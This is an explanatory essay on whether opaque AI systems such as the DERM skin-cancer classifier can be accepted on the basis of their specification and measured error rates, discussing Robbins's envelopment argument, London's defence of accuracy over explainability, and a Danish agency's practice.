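# Judging an AI system's acceptability from its specification, without knowing how it reaches decisions

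## What is a specification, and what makes a risk acceptable?

A mole classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph of a mole and labels it "malignant" or "benign". Good ones catch about as many skin cancers as dermatologists do, but nobody, including their developers, can explain why a particular photograph got one label and not the other. Engineers have built similar programs to read X-rays and detect fraud, and people disagree about whether to rely on results that no one can explain. The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues in *AI and the path to envelopment* that people can accept the mole classifier without an explanation if they know its purpose, its inputs, where it operates and its possible outputs. Envelopment means confining a machine to an environment in which it can do its task without causing harm.

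One such program is DERM, a mole classifier sold by the company Skin Analytics. It discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported in October that DERM had gone live across 18 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in England's public health service.

### Why a program can be opaque when every number in it is readable

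A programmer chooses the rules of an ordinary program, whereas the developers of a mole classifier choose much less. They pick its general form, usually a neural network, which is a long mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple threshold function. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe how a learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on labelled examples, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. The developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training, and usually put it to use if it does well.

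After training, the developers have a file with every weight in it. They can read any number and repeat any multiplication, but they cannot say which features of a photograph pushed the result towards "malignant". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives two reasons. The weights interact nonlinearly, so knowing each one is not enough to know what they do together. Networks also often represent abstract features that do not correspond to particular weights, so a person who reads the weights is looking at the wrong level. Watching the training does not help much either. Stein and Raidl argue that small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different behaviour, and that some of this opacity may be irreducible because the properties that cause it are fundamental to how networks learn.

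The usual definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so the same program can be opaque to a patient and transparent to an engineer.

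Whether a system is opaque depends on which elements of its computation count as "relevant". In a 2004 passage that Durán (2025) quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Humphreys attributed opacity to speed, so that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. That seems too optimistic for a learned classifier. Someone who checked every multiplication would know that the arithmetic was right but still couldn't tell a patient why her mole was classified as malignant. Zednik counts an element as relevant only if the person can cite it to explain the output, and single multiplications fail that test. A system is therefore opaque if people cannot understand why it produced a given output, even when they can read all of its computations.

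Secrecy is a separate obstacle. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, but Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. Court-ordered disclosure could in principle make COMPAS understandable, but not a neural network. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, adds a third source of opacity, the reader's lack of technical skill. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who could know the reasons for a decision. Opacity is "shallow" if a bank could find out why its system refused a loan but does not tell the applicant, "standard" if the bank's experts do not know either, and "deep" if they could not possibly find out.

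Real products mix these. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dermatologist who receives a DERM diagnosis does not see how the program reached it. For example, the label "melanoma" might stand for a 5% chance of melanoma. The company could presumably display that percentage, but how the program produced it would remain opaque.

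### Function, inputs, boundaries and outputs

A specification is an explicit statement of a system's function, inputs, boundaries and outputs. The function is the task the system is meant to perform, stated precisely enough to test whether it succeeds. The inputs are the data that reach the system, taken in combination. The boundaries are the physical or virtual limits on where it operates, which also limit the situations that can arise. The outputs are everything it can do or return. Robbins also includes the training data, with good reason, since a classifier trained mostly on fair skin does poorly on dark skin. This definition leaves them out because they describe how a system was made rather than what it does in use.

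Robbins contrasts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with a driverless car. The DERM column draws on NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that evaluates medical technologies for the English health service.

| | AlphaGo | Driverless car | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Win at Go | Drive from one place to another | Sort out the lesions that need no urgent attention from a dermatologist |
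| Inputs | A board position | The combined readings of many sensors | Photographs through a skin-magnifying lens |
| Boundaries | The game of Go | Almost any road, weather and traffic | Adults with suspected skin cancer whom a family doctor has referred; no lesions under hair, on palms, soles or mucous membranes, or involving nails |
| Outputs | A legal move | Each turn, swerve, acceleration and stop | One of seven labels, from "melanoma" to "benign" |

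AlphaGo may play a surprising move, but it will be a legal move of Go and will hurt nobody. Robbins says this would be true even if someone fed it live street-camera footage from all over the world. A self-driving car, by contrast, receives inputs that no one can fully list, and its outputs can kill people.

A system's function can differ from its output, although the two coincide in simple machines. Robbins imagines one such machine, a program that advises people whether to wear a jacket and can only return "jacket" or "no jacket". The car's function, by contrast, is to get to a destination, while its outputs are actions such as turning the wheel. This distinction matters for testing. When Earnshaw and colleagues compared DERM's labels with laboratory results for 318 biopsied lesions, DERM gave the exact diagnosis only 28.6% of the time, against 61.6% for dermatologists. However, it succeeded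 at its function, flagging cancers, 95.3% of the time. DERM is designed to return the most dangerous type when a lesion has features of several, so the low accuracy of its labels would be the wrong reason to reject it.

A machine's boundaries depend on where people put it, unlike its inputs, which depend on its sensors and code. Durán's account of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch, illustrates the difference. Engineers had reused a software module from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked on every flight. The input was still a number for horizontal velocity, but the new rocket flew differently, and the number grew too large for the space the module reserved for it.

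Because DERM's boundaries are tight, about a quarter of the lesions that doctors refer urgently are ineligible for it, by the company's figures. Even a specification this plain can leave details unsettled. NICE describes an analysis of lens photographs, while Earnshaw and colleagues write that the algorithm also takes the patient's clinical history into account. Somebody judging DERM by its specification would need to know which is right.

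### Explanations, and the people who ask for them

An explanation is an account of why a system gave one output and not another. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warns that the field has no agreed definitions here, but it is common to distinguish interpretable models from post hoc explanations. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. One example is a short decision tree that refers a patient if a mole is wider than a set number of millimetres and has a ragged edge. A post hoc explanation comes from a second method, which approximates an opaque model after the fact. The technique LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. For a brain scan, it can mark the regions that seem to have counted most towards a prediction of Alzheimer's disease.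 Because these regions come from the approximation, they may not reflect what happened inside the original model.

Different people want different explanations. Zednik, borrowing a scheme from Tomsett and colleagues, distinguishes those who build a system, those who operate it or act on its output, those who audit it, and those whom the decision affects. The developer of a mole classifier wants to know why it fails on certain lesions in order to fix it. The dermatologist using it wants to know whether to rely on this result. A regulator is more likely to ask about the system as a whole, for instance whether it works equally well on all skin colours. The patient wants to know about her own mole, in words she can follow, and a list of weights or a coloured heat map may not help her. Müller adds that a person who asks "why?" about a refused credit card usually wants a justification, and an account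 of causes would not satisfy her.

### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

Risk is the severity of a harm combined with its probability. Two classifiers that each miss five skin cancers in a hundred carry different risks if one misses melanomas, the deadliest kind, and the other misses basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Durán reports that Humphreys came to think a single grave error can destroy confidence in an algorithm even if it hardly changes the algorithm's overall record.

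Three measures describe how likely a classifier is to be wrong. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer. Suppose doctors refer 1,000 lesions, of which 6% are cancers (NICE's figure for urgent referrals), and a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%.

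| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Lesions referred | 1,000 |
| Cancers (6%) | 60 |
| Harmless lesions | 940 |
| Cancers flagged (95% of 60) | 57 |
| Cancers missed | 3 |
| Harmless lesions cleared (70% of 940) | 658 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 282 |
| All lesions flagged (57 + 282) | 339 |
| Positive predictive value (57 ÷ 339) | 17% |
| Cancers among cleared lesions (3 ÷ 661) | 0.5% |

Five out of six alarms are false, although the program catches nearly every cancer, because harmless lesions are so much more common than cancers. The example is somewhat generous, since the specificities that NICE cites for DERM range from 42% to about 73%.

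Positive predictive value depends on the group of people tested, so a value measured in one setting should not be applied to another. Earnshaw and colleagues found that DERM had a specificity of only 21% but a positive predictive value of 46.5%, far higher than in the example. They counted only lesions that were biopsied, and by their figures roughly four in ten of those were cancers. As they acknowledge, the 21% also understates DERM's specificity across all referrals, because most of the obviously harmless lesions were not biopsied and so were not counted.

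Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold score at which the program raises an alarm. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a study, PROVE-AI, whose investigators chose that threshold in advance to reach a sensitivity of 95%. On 603 lesions, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%. It missed 3 of 95 melanomas and raised a false alarm on about 318 of the other 508 lesions.

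### Three standards for an acceptable risk

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a standard as well as these figures, and the three standards in common use can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

The most modest standard is that a system do no worse than present practice. NICE's committee applied this reasoning to DERM. In one study DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97.0%; in another DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient caught 93.8%. The margins of error overlapped, and the committee agreed that there was no evidence of DERM being less sensitive. That is weak evidence of equivalence, because neither study tested for it, as the committee noted, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. The comparison also depends on whose practice serves as the baseline. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted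 Melanoma Diagnostics*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma at 78.6% overall, but its nine studies range from 41.8% to 96.6%, so a classifier could beat the average and still be a bad replacement for a good clinic.

A fixed limit avoids the dispute over baselines. Someone decides beforehand that a classifier may miss, say, five cancers in a hundred, and holds it to that limit however well dermatologists do. DERM's sensitivity of 94.0% satisfied NICE's committee in the comparison with dermatologists, but it would not quite meet this limit, and the average dermatologist in the meta-analysis would fall far short of it. The difficulty is then choosing the limit, because no trial can determine what it should be.

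The third standard requires people to reduce a risk as far as is reasonable, or "as low as reasonably practicable", as British safety engineers put it. A system can pass both other tests and fail this one if a cheap safeguard is available but not used. For DERM, the obvious safeguard is a second look by a health professional, which NICE's outside assessors thought would raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. In the worked example, staff would re-read 661 cleared lesions and find just under two of the three missed cancers. At NICE's price of £8.20 per review, this would cost about £5,400, or about £3,000 for each extra cancer found. The full cost would be higher because reviewers also send harmless lesions on to a clinic; at two trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges.

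NICE called for this review for patients with black or brown skin, on whom there is little evidence, and otherwise left it as a protocol for use when necessary. Earnshaw and colleagues are more cautious and think that removing the human check may be premature. At their hospital, human reviewers checked 311 of DERM's diagnoses, and four lesions that DERM had labelled benign proved to be cancers (three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma). The two judgements differ more about the standard than about the data. NICE relied on the comparison with a dermatologist working alone, while Earnshaw and colleagues compared DERM alone with DERM plus a reviewer.

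## How can a specification be enough to accept an opaque system?

A dishwasher can clean plates without being able to tell a plate from a saucepan lid. Its designers built a closed box in which jets of hot water are enough, rather than a robot that stands at a sink. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, uses the dishwasher as an everyday example of envelopment. In robotics, he explains, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach, and manufacturers have long arranged factories around their robots. He argues that people now do the same to the rest of the world, mostly without noticing. If driverless vehicles get around more easily than they did, he thinks it is because their surroundings have come to suit their limited abilities.

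Robbins compares the dishwasher with a humanoid robot that washes dishes in an ordinary kitchen. The robot would keep encountering new things, and it might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Its task would also be vague, since "wash dishes" could include collecting dirty cups from all over the house and sweeping up broken glass. The dishwasher avoids both problems because little can happen inside its box and its owner knows exactly what it is for. Robbins uses the envelope, which Floridi uses to explain why a machine succeeds, to decide whether people should accept the machine at all.

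That change needs an argument, because a machine can succeed without being acceptable: a well-enveloped robot in a weapons factory may do its job perfectly. Robbins does not number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Some opaque systems are valuable because they do not work by reasons that people can put into words, so a demand for such reasons would throw the benefit away.
2. Before accepting a system, people need to know what harm it could do where they mean to use it. Harm includes lost money, privacy and freedom as well as injury.
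3. A system does harm only by returning some output in some situation.
4. People can find out which situations a system may meet and which outputs it may return without knowing how it chooses among them. They need to know its function, inputs, boundaries and outputs, and also its training data.
5. With this knowledge they can confine the system so that it does no harm, or judge that the remaining risk is worth taking, or see that they can do neither.
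6. If they cannot foresee the inputs, they can accept the system only if none of its outputs would do harm, whatever the input.

Conclusion: an opaque system is acceptable if people have enveloped it, and unacceptable if they cannot.

Robbins does not always defend a conclusion quite this strong. Early in the paper he says that opaque algorithms are acceptable when enveloped, but by the end he describes envelopment as a first step, to be followed by other judgements. The later wording fits the rest of his paper better.

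### When the boundaries or the outputs do all the work

Robbins's clearest case is a fighting robot. Its outputs are rotating blades and swinging hammers, and nobody knows its inputs, its training data or how it decides what to do. A television show in which robots fight each other could still use it, because the arena walls keep it away from people. A machine that fires bullets might be acceptable for similar reasons if it stood in a bulletproof room and fired only when its user told it to.

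With the Go program, the outputs make the machine safe and the boundaries hardly matter. The jacket adviser is a similar case with less restricted inputs. Robbins lets it use weather reports, the user's voice and pictures of the user's face, and even fetch other data if that improves its advice. No one could list all the combinations of inputs, but he does not think this rules the machine out, because it has only two outputs.

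These cases lead to the central step of the argument. Where a machine may meet situations that nobody has foreseen, Robbins writes, its outputs "must be such that it does not matter". Some notation makes it easier to see why. Let *S* be the set of situations that a system can meet within its boundaries, and *O* the set of outputs it can return. Let *h*(*s*, *o*) be the harm that follows if it returns output *o* in situation *s*, and let *t* be the level at which harm becomes serious. The system is safe in the worst case if

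*h*(*s*, *o*) < *t* for every *s* in *S* and every *o* in *O*.

This condition does not depend on how the system picks its output, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands how it does so. Under this argument, the worst-case argument, people can accept the system because no permitted output could do serious harm. The arena meets the condition by limiting *S* to situations with no people in them. If nobody can say what *S* contains, it can't be limited this way, and the outputs have to be harmless in every situation.

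Whether an output is harmless also depends on what people use it for. A Go move is harmless because only a game depends on it. If a company used the same moves to steer a crane, the program and its list of outputs would be unchanged, but the worst-case argument would fail. The jacket adviser is safe only for someone who can tolerate being cold for an hour. A hiker who relied on it before a winter climb could be seriously harmed. The argument therefore needs to specify how people will use the outputs as well as what the outputs are.

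### Why the mole classifier needs test results

The mole classifier fails the worst-case condition, because a patient with a melanoma can die if the classifier labels it benign. Robbins accepts the classifier anyway, because he thinks its inability to explain its outputs should not count as a problem if it is more effective than dermatologists.

This is an error-rate argument, which accepts a system because its harmful errors, though possible, are rare enough and someone has measured how rare. Write *f*(*s*) for the output that the system actually returns in situation *s*. The argument then requires that

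the share of situations in which *h*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) ≥ *t* is no more than *r*,

where *r* is the highest rate of serious errors that people will accept. The opaque rule *f* has come back into the condition. So has the frequency with which different situations arise, because a classifier that fails on a rare kind of melanoma does less harm than one that fails on a common kind. A specification contains neither. Someone has to run the system on a sample of cases and count.

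A program that labelled moles by tossing a coin would have the same specified function, inputs, boundaries and outputs as a good classifier. Judged by the specification alone, the two would be equally acceptable. A better specification could include a performance figure, for instance that the classifier flags 95% of cancers. That would help a buyer, but someone would still have to test the classifier to find out whether the claim was true.

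Robbins writes that it would be unethical to use a mole classifier outside a test while nobody knows how often it succeeds. But he doesn't separate the two arguments. He says that no explanation is needed because people know the classifier's inputs, training data, function and outputs. That conclusion doesn't follow unless they also know the test results.

The specification is still useful to the people who run the test. They can use the function to determine what counts as success, and the inputs and boundaries to decide which cases to sample. From the list of outputs, they can see which mistakes are possible and count missed cancers separately from false alarms. Robbins similarly says that a precise specification of a machine provides a standard for judging how well it works.

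His triage robot is an example of a system without that help. The robot would look at and talk to patients as they arrive at a hospital, then decide their place in the queue. A harmless-sounding output such as "fourth in line" could kill a patient whose condition is worse than it looks. Robbins accepts that the robot might do less harm overall than human staff, but he rejects it because there are so many possible inputs that checking this would be "next to impossible", especially before the robot had been used.

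That seems too strong. A hospital could let the robot rank patients for some months while nurses kept making the decisions, and then compare the two rankings with what happened to the patients. This would give a fair idea of the robot's errors on typical patients at that hospital. We would learn little about unusual patients, or about a hospital in another city. Robbins has a point here, because we can't tell what a sample represents without knowing the range of situations the system will meet.

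The calculation can also take present practice into account, as the standards for acceptable risk did. Robbins argues that a program which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest leaves a caller no worse off than without it when it misses one. If *h* includes only the harm a system adds to what would have happened without it, some systems with imperfect outputs meet the worst-case condition. DERM cannot meet it this way when it discharges patients on its own, because a dermatologist might have caught a cancer that DERM missed.

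### Machines that nobody can envelop

Enveloping a driverless car would mean rebuilding the roads. Robbins describes signs and lane markings that would send signals to the car, so that mud or fog could not hide a stop sign from it. Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have to stay off the road because they are unpredictable, and the car would be unable to leave the enveloped zone. He says that if such an envelope is too difficult to build, it would be unethical to deploy the machine.

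He defends this with a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the machine anyway. Either people know too little about the machine to design an envelope, and so cannot prevent the harm, or they know it will cause harm where they intend to put it but find an envelope too costly or impractical. His example of the first case is Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard their talk as a series of commands, but other owners could not learn from this how to prevent the same thing. Robbins places driverless cars in the second case. He thinks regulators, users and bystanders should accept neither situation.

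The case against the Echo is fairly convincing, since an owner who cannot say what the device might do has nothing to weigh. The case against the car is weaker. It rejects the car because we know it will cause some harm, although people already accept a great deal of harm from human drivers. Robbins reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, accused opponents of driverless cars of "killing people" by delaying a safer technology. Musk's argument relies on error rates, like the one for the mole classifier, but Robbins rejects it. He writes that no calculation can change the disturbing thought that a car might hit a pedestrian for reasons nobody knows.

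Perhaps Robbins is applying a stricter standard to cars than to moles. A more charitable reading is that an error rate measured on some roads proves little about all roads, and that the manufacturers of 2019 had not said which roads they meant. Robbins complains that Tesla did not tell buyers whether the automatic mode was only for new roads on clear days. But a maker who stated that limit, and built the car so that it would not drive itself anywhere else, would have partly enveloped the car without rebuilding anything. Testers could then measure the error rate on those roads. A car is harder to envelop the more places it is meant to drive, and Robbins mostly considers a car that goes everywhere. He accepts that his requirements also exclude general AI, which he did not expect soon.

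An envelope can also be objectionable in itself. Floridi worries that people will end up adjusting to their technologies because that is the only way to make things work. Robbins adds that if governments spent their road budgets on driverless cars, people who could not afford one would drive on crumbling roads. He advises working out what envelope a machine would need before introducing it, so that people can still decide it is not worth having.

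The car contains many models, each feeding the next. One might take a picture of the car's interior and return the number of people inside. Its inputs, outputs and function are clear, and a wrong count seems to harm nobody. Robbins argues that even a car made entirely of such parts must be judged as a whole, because its users experience its turning and braking. A manufacturer therefore can't show that the car is acceptable by pointing to the parts alone. Robbins also requires an envelope for each part, and treats the manufacturer as the user of the parts.

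This seems right, and the worst-case condition helps to explain why. If the car used the passenger count to decide which airbags to arm, a wrong count could kill someone. Whether a part's outputs are harmless depends on how the rest of the system uses them, so parts that are harmless on their own can still make a harmful system. The Ariane 5 software module, too, failed only in its new surroundings. But if only the whole system had a specification, engineers would find it hard to trace a fault.

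### Training data as a fifth requirement

The worst-case argument does not depend on training data. A legal move of Go would be harmless whatever games the program had learned from. When errors can cause harm, training data matter because they affect how often a system goes wrong and for whom. Robbins points out that two programs with identical code can behave very differently if they learned from different examples. A facial recognition program that learned only from the faces of old white men will work badly for young black women.

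He suggests that a buyer who knows this should either test the program on the missing group or not use it for them. Testing would supply an error rate, and restricting the use would narrow the boundaries. The training data are useful here mainly because they show the buyer where to look for problems, so a buyer who already had reliable error rates for every group would need them much less.

His other example is the programs some police forces use to predict crime from past records. Where those records are biased against African Americans, Robbins says that nobody should use the program. He does not think an envelope would help; developers should correct the data if they can. A test might well miss the bias, because testers would probably compare the predictions with later police records. If the police went on working as before, those records would share the bias and the program would look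 accurate. Somebody has to know where the data came from to discover the problem.

So the fifth requirement goes beyond a specification, but it provides much less than an explanation. A patient could have a complete list of the training photographs and still not know why the system classified her mole as "benign".

### What Robbins leaves to other arguments

Robbins concedes that envelopment is not enough on its own. A machine built to design a superbug could have a perfect specification, and nothing in the argument so far would rule out that function. He also thinks an opaque system should not decide loans, even though "approve" and "refuse" are as clear a pair of outputs as "malignant" and "benign", because a person who is refused a loan deserves reasons.

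Robbins has since tried to specify which functions opaque machines should not perform. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) proposes that they return only descriptions. A camera system might label a man "loitering" and "solitary", which a person can check, but not "suspicious", which includes a judgement that something is wrong with him. A person should make that judgement and take responsibility for it. His 2025 paper, *What machines shouldn't do*, adds that nobody can tell how effective a machine is if its outputs are evaluations.

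The error-rate argument requires a way to identify errors. Laboratory tests can show that a lesion labelled "benign" was a melanoma, but there is no comparable test for whether a man labelled "suspicious" really was. Without a way to identify errors there is no error rate, so a system with such outputs could be accepted only if none of them could do serious harm. Descriptions and value judgements are not always easy to separate. DERM's labels are descriptions, but someone also has to decide how likely a cancer must be before a patient sees a dermatologist, which is a value judgement. On Robbins's account, people should make that judgement themselves, for instance by setting the threshold in advance.

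The other gaps are effectiveness and social effects. An enveloped machine may be very bad at its job, which is a reason not to use it. It may also work as intended and still change society for the worse. Robbins gives the example of guns. People know what goes into a gun and what comes out, and a person decides each time whether to fire, but Robbins thinks the United States would be better off if fewer people had that choice. A list of inputs and outputs would not reveal this harm, because it comes from what large numbers of people do once the machine is available.

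### Understanding a system through its purpose and behaviour

Robbins assumes that nobody can follow how these systems decide. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, objects to calling them inscrutable. He argues that people can understand a system through its design, by asking what its makers wanted it to do and why they built it as they did, and through its inputs, its outputs and what happens as a result. He also argues that somebody always decided the system was fit for a purpose, and that others can examine that person's reasons.

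Kroll takes safety engineering as a model. Aircraft designers start from properties that must always hold, for example that moving a pilot's control moves the corresponding surface of the plane. From this they might derive the requirement that several motors drive the same surface, in case one fails. A worst-case argument needs properties of this kind because they hold whatever else the system does. Developers can seldom guarantee much about what a neural network will choose, but they can often surround it with ordinary code that blocks certain outputs.

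He also separates the question of whether a system meets its specification from the question of whether the specification is right. For example, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll explains that this follows mathematically from the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone, combined with the two groups' different arrest rates. A test of whether COMPAS met that requirement would have found no problem. ProPublica found the disparity by looking at outcomes, and people then had to decide whether the designers had chosen the right requirement.

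Kroll's argument supports less than his title suggests. Someone may know what a mole classifier's developers wanted and how often it errs without knowing why it cleared a particular mole. Kroll more or less grants this. He says that audits can never be guaranteed to reveal a system's mechanism, and that in many cases people may not need to understand it precisely. He and Robbins agree on that point. Kroll mainly adds a demand for records of who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know that the system meets the requirements. He also wants operators to keep measuring after release, because the designers' assumptions may stop holding as the world changes.

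These records can reveal faults that accuracy figures would not show. Kroll imagines a lender whose model has learned that well-dressed people repay their loans. The correlation may be real, because people with higher incomes tend to dress better, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up. He thinks reviewers should reject such a model. If the list of inputs included photographs of applicants, reviewers could become suspicious without looking inside the model.

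### How a Danish agency enveloped its models

Robbins's examples are mostly imaginary or brief. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied an organisation that does something similar every day. The Danish Business Authority, with about 700 employees, keeps a register of some 809,000 companies. It had eight machine-learning projects, including one that checks whether a company's founding document has a signature and another that looks for signs of fraud among new companies. The researchers interviewed staff between 2018 and 2020, and one researcher worked at the agency and kept a diary. The staff had not taken their methods from Robbins. The researchers noticed the resemblance while analysing the interviews.

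The signature checker shows why a written specification is not enough to establish an envelope. The checker was meant to receive an image of a founding document. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document. The developers had trained it on black-and-white documents, but nothing prevented other pictures from reaching it. They then added a filter that rejects any image that does not show a paper document. In the notation above, *S* should be the set of situations a system can actually encounter, which may be much larger than the set its makers had in mind.

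The agency used several such methods. The costs in the table come from staff descriptions, and the last column lists the questions each method leaves unanswered.

| Method | What it limited | What it cost | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in front of the signature checker | The images that reach the model | An extra screening step | How often the filter is wrong |
| Correction of poor photographs of identity documents | Errors caused by the angle of the picture | Trial and error by the developers | Other weaknesses in software that the agency had not written |
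| No learning during use | Unplanned changes in a model's behaviour | Regular retraining, with time from data scientists and case workers | What happens when the world changes between trainings |
| Confidence scores, with thresholds that staff can move | The outputs that staff act on | Time to set thresholds and look at doubtful cases | Whether the scores are accurate |
| A case worker's decision at the end | What a model can bring about by itself | A person's time on each case | How many errors the person catches |

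A changing world is a practical problem. A case worker recalled that the agency had once found a lot of fraud among bakeries, and that some colleagues still wanted a model to find more cases exactly like those, even though the bakeries had since switched to selling flowers or making computers. When staff found a model's output useless, they could mute the model until the developers had retrained it. An envelope of this sort needs regular maintenance, unlike the dishwasher's box, which a factory makes once.

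The case worker's decision matters most for the argument. The agency didn't let any customer-facing model decide anything unsupervised, so this model only made suggestions. If the worker reliably catches bad suggestions, the system comes close to satisfying the worst-case condition. For signatures, the worker probably does reliably catch them, because the worker can see on the page whether anyone has signed it. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the answer doesn't involve the neural network.

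Fraud is different, because no one can see at a glance whether a new company will commit it. The agency's fraud model used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and which Asatiani and colleagues count as hard to explain. The worker who received its warnings could not follow how the model produced them or quickly check whether they were right. Developers said they passed difficult cases to people who knew the field. That is sensible, but its value depends on how often those people are right, and the study reports no error rates for the models or the staff who checked them. The study is good evidence that an organisation can build and maintain envelopes, but much weaker evidence that the envelopes prevented harm.

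Asatiani and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied a single public body and could not follow the long-term effects. They warn against accepting an opaque model before making a serious effort to find an interpretable one that works as well. They heard no discussion of whether a model should do a particular job at all, probably because government regulations had already fixed each system's purpose. A private company would often have to decide that for itself.

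## Why not require an explanation first?

Robbins would accept a mole classifier that nobody can explain if it did better than dermatologists. Many people would want an explanation first, as they would from a doctor. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine itself has often failed to meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. For half a century they have given patients lithium to stabilise their moods, and the reason it helps is still uncertain.

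London also thinks that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually disproved the theory. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because participants taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those who were not.

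Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Medical knowledge is less complete, so London trusts a good trial more than the theory meant to explain its result. He calls a hospital's blanket preference for simple systems over more accurate opaque ones "a lethal prejudice". The extra mistakes would mean missed diseases and needless tests for patients.

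The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same in every hospital, while a classifier can come to depend on the practices of the hospital that supplied its data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not a medical finding. Such a network may do much worse where the equipment is different.

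London's answer is that developers should test a system on several data sets, find the conditions under which it fails, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. Hospitals should then use it only for the tasks on which it has passed, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. Together, these requirements amount to asking for a specification and an error rate.

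### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

A case from the mid-1990s seems to count against London's argument. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

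Another method in the project learned readable if-then rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

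Critics of opaque models conclude that people need to be able to read a model before they trust it. London thinks the problem was the question. The models estimated

*P*(death | the patient's features, usual care),

and they were right that this was low for asthma patients. The hospitals needed to know

*P*(death | the patient's features, no hospital care).

Records of patients who had all received the usual care could not show how patients would fare without it, whether or not they had asthma. Correcting the asthma weight therefore fixed one visible error but left the underlying problem. In terms of a specification, the models were performing the wrong function. London argues that with detailed records of treatment, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. He also warns that readable models can make people overconfident, because people may mistake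 an association for a cause.

London's diagnosis is convincing, but it leaves open how the researchers would have noticed the problem without a readable rule. The model's prediction of low risk for asthma patients would have looked correct in a test on patients held back from training. It would also have looked correct in a trial run where doctors still made the decisions, because they would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. The trial run suggested earlier for Robbins's triage robot has the same weakness.

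Someone could have found the problem by asking how hospitals treated each group of patients, but only if they had thought of the right groups. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the old networks had probably learned about chest pain too. Nobody knew, because the rule-based method had not produced a rule about it. The case gives developers a good reason to read a model before release if they can, but it is much weaker evidence that a doctor needs an explanation for each patient.

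### What makes an algorithm reliable?

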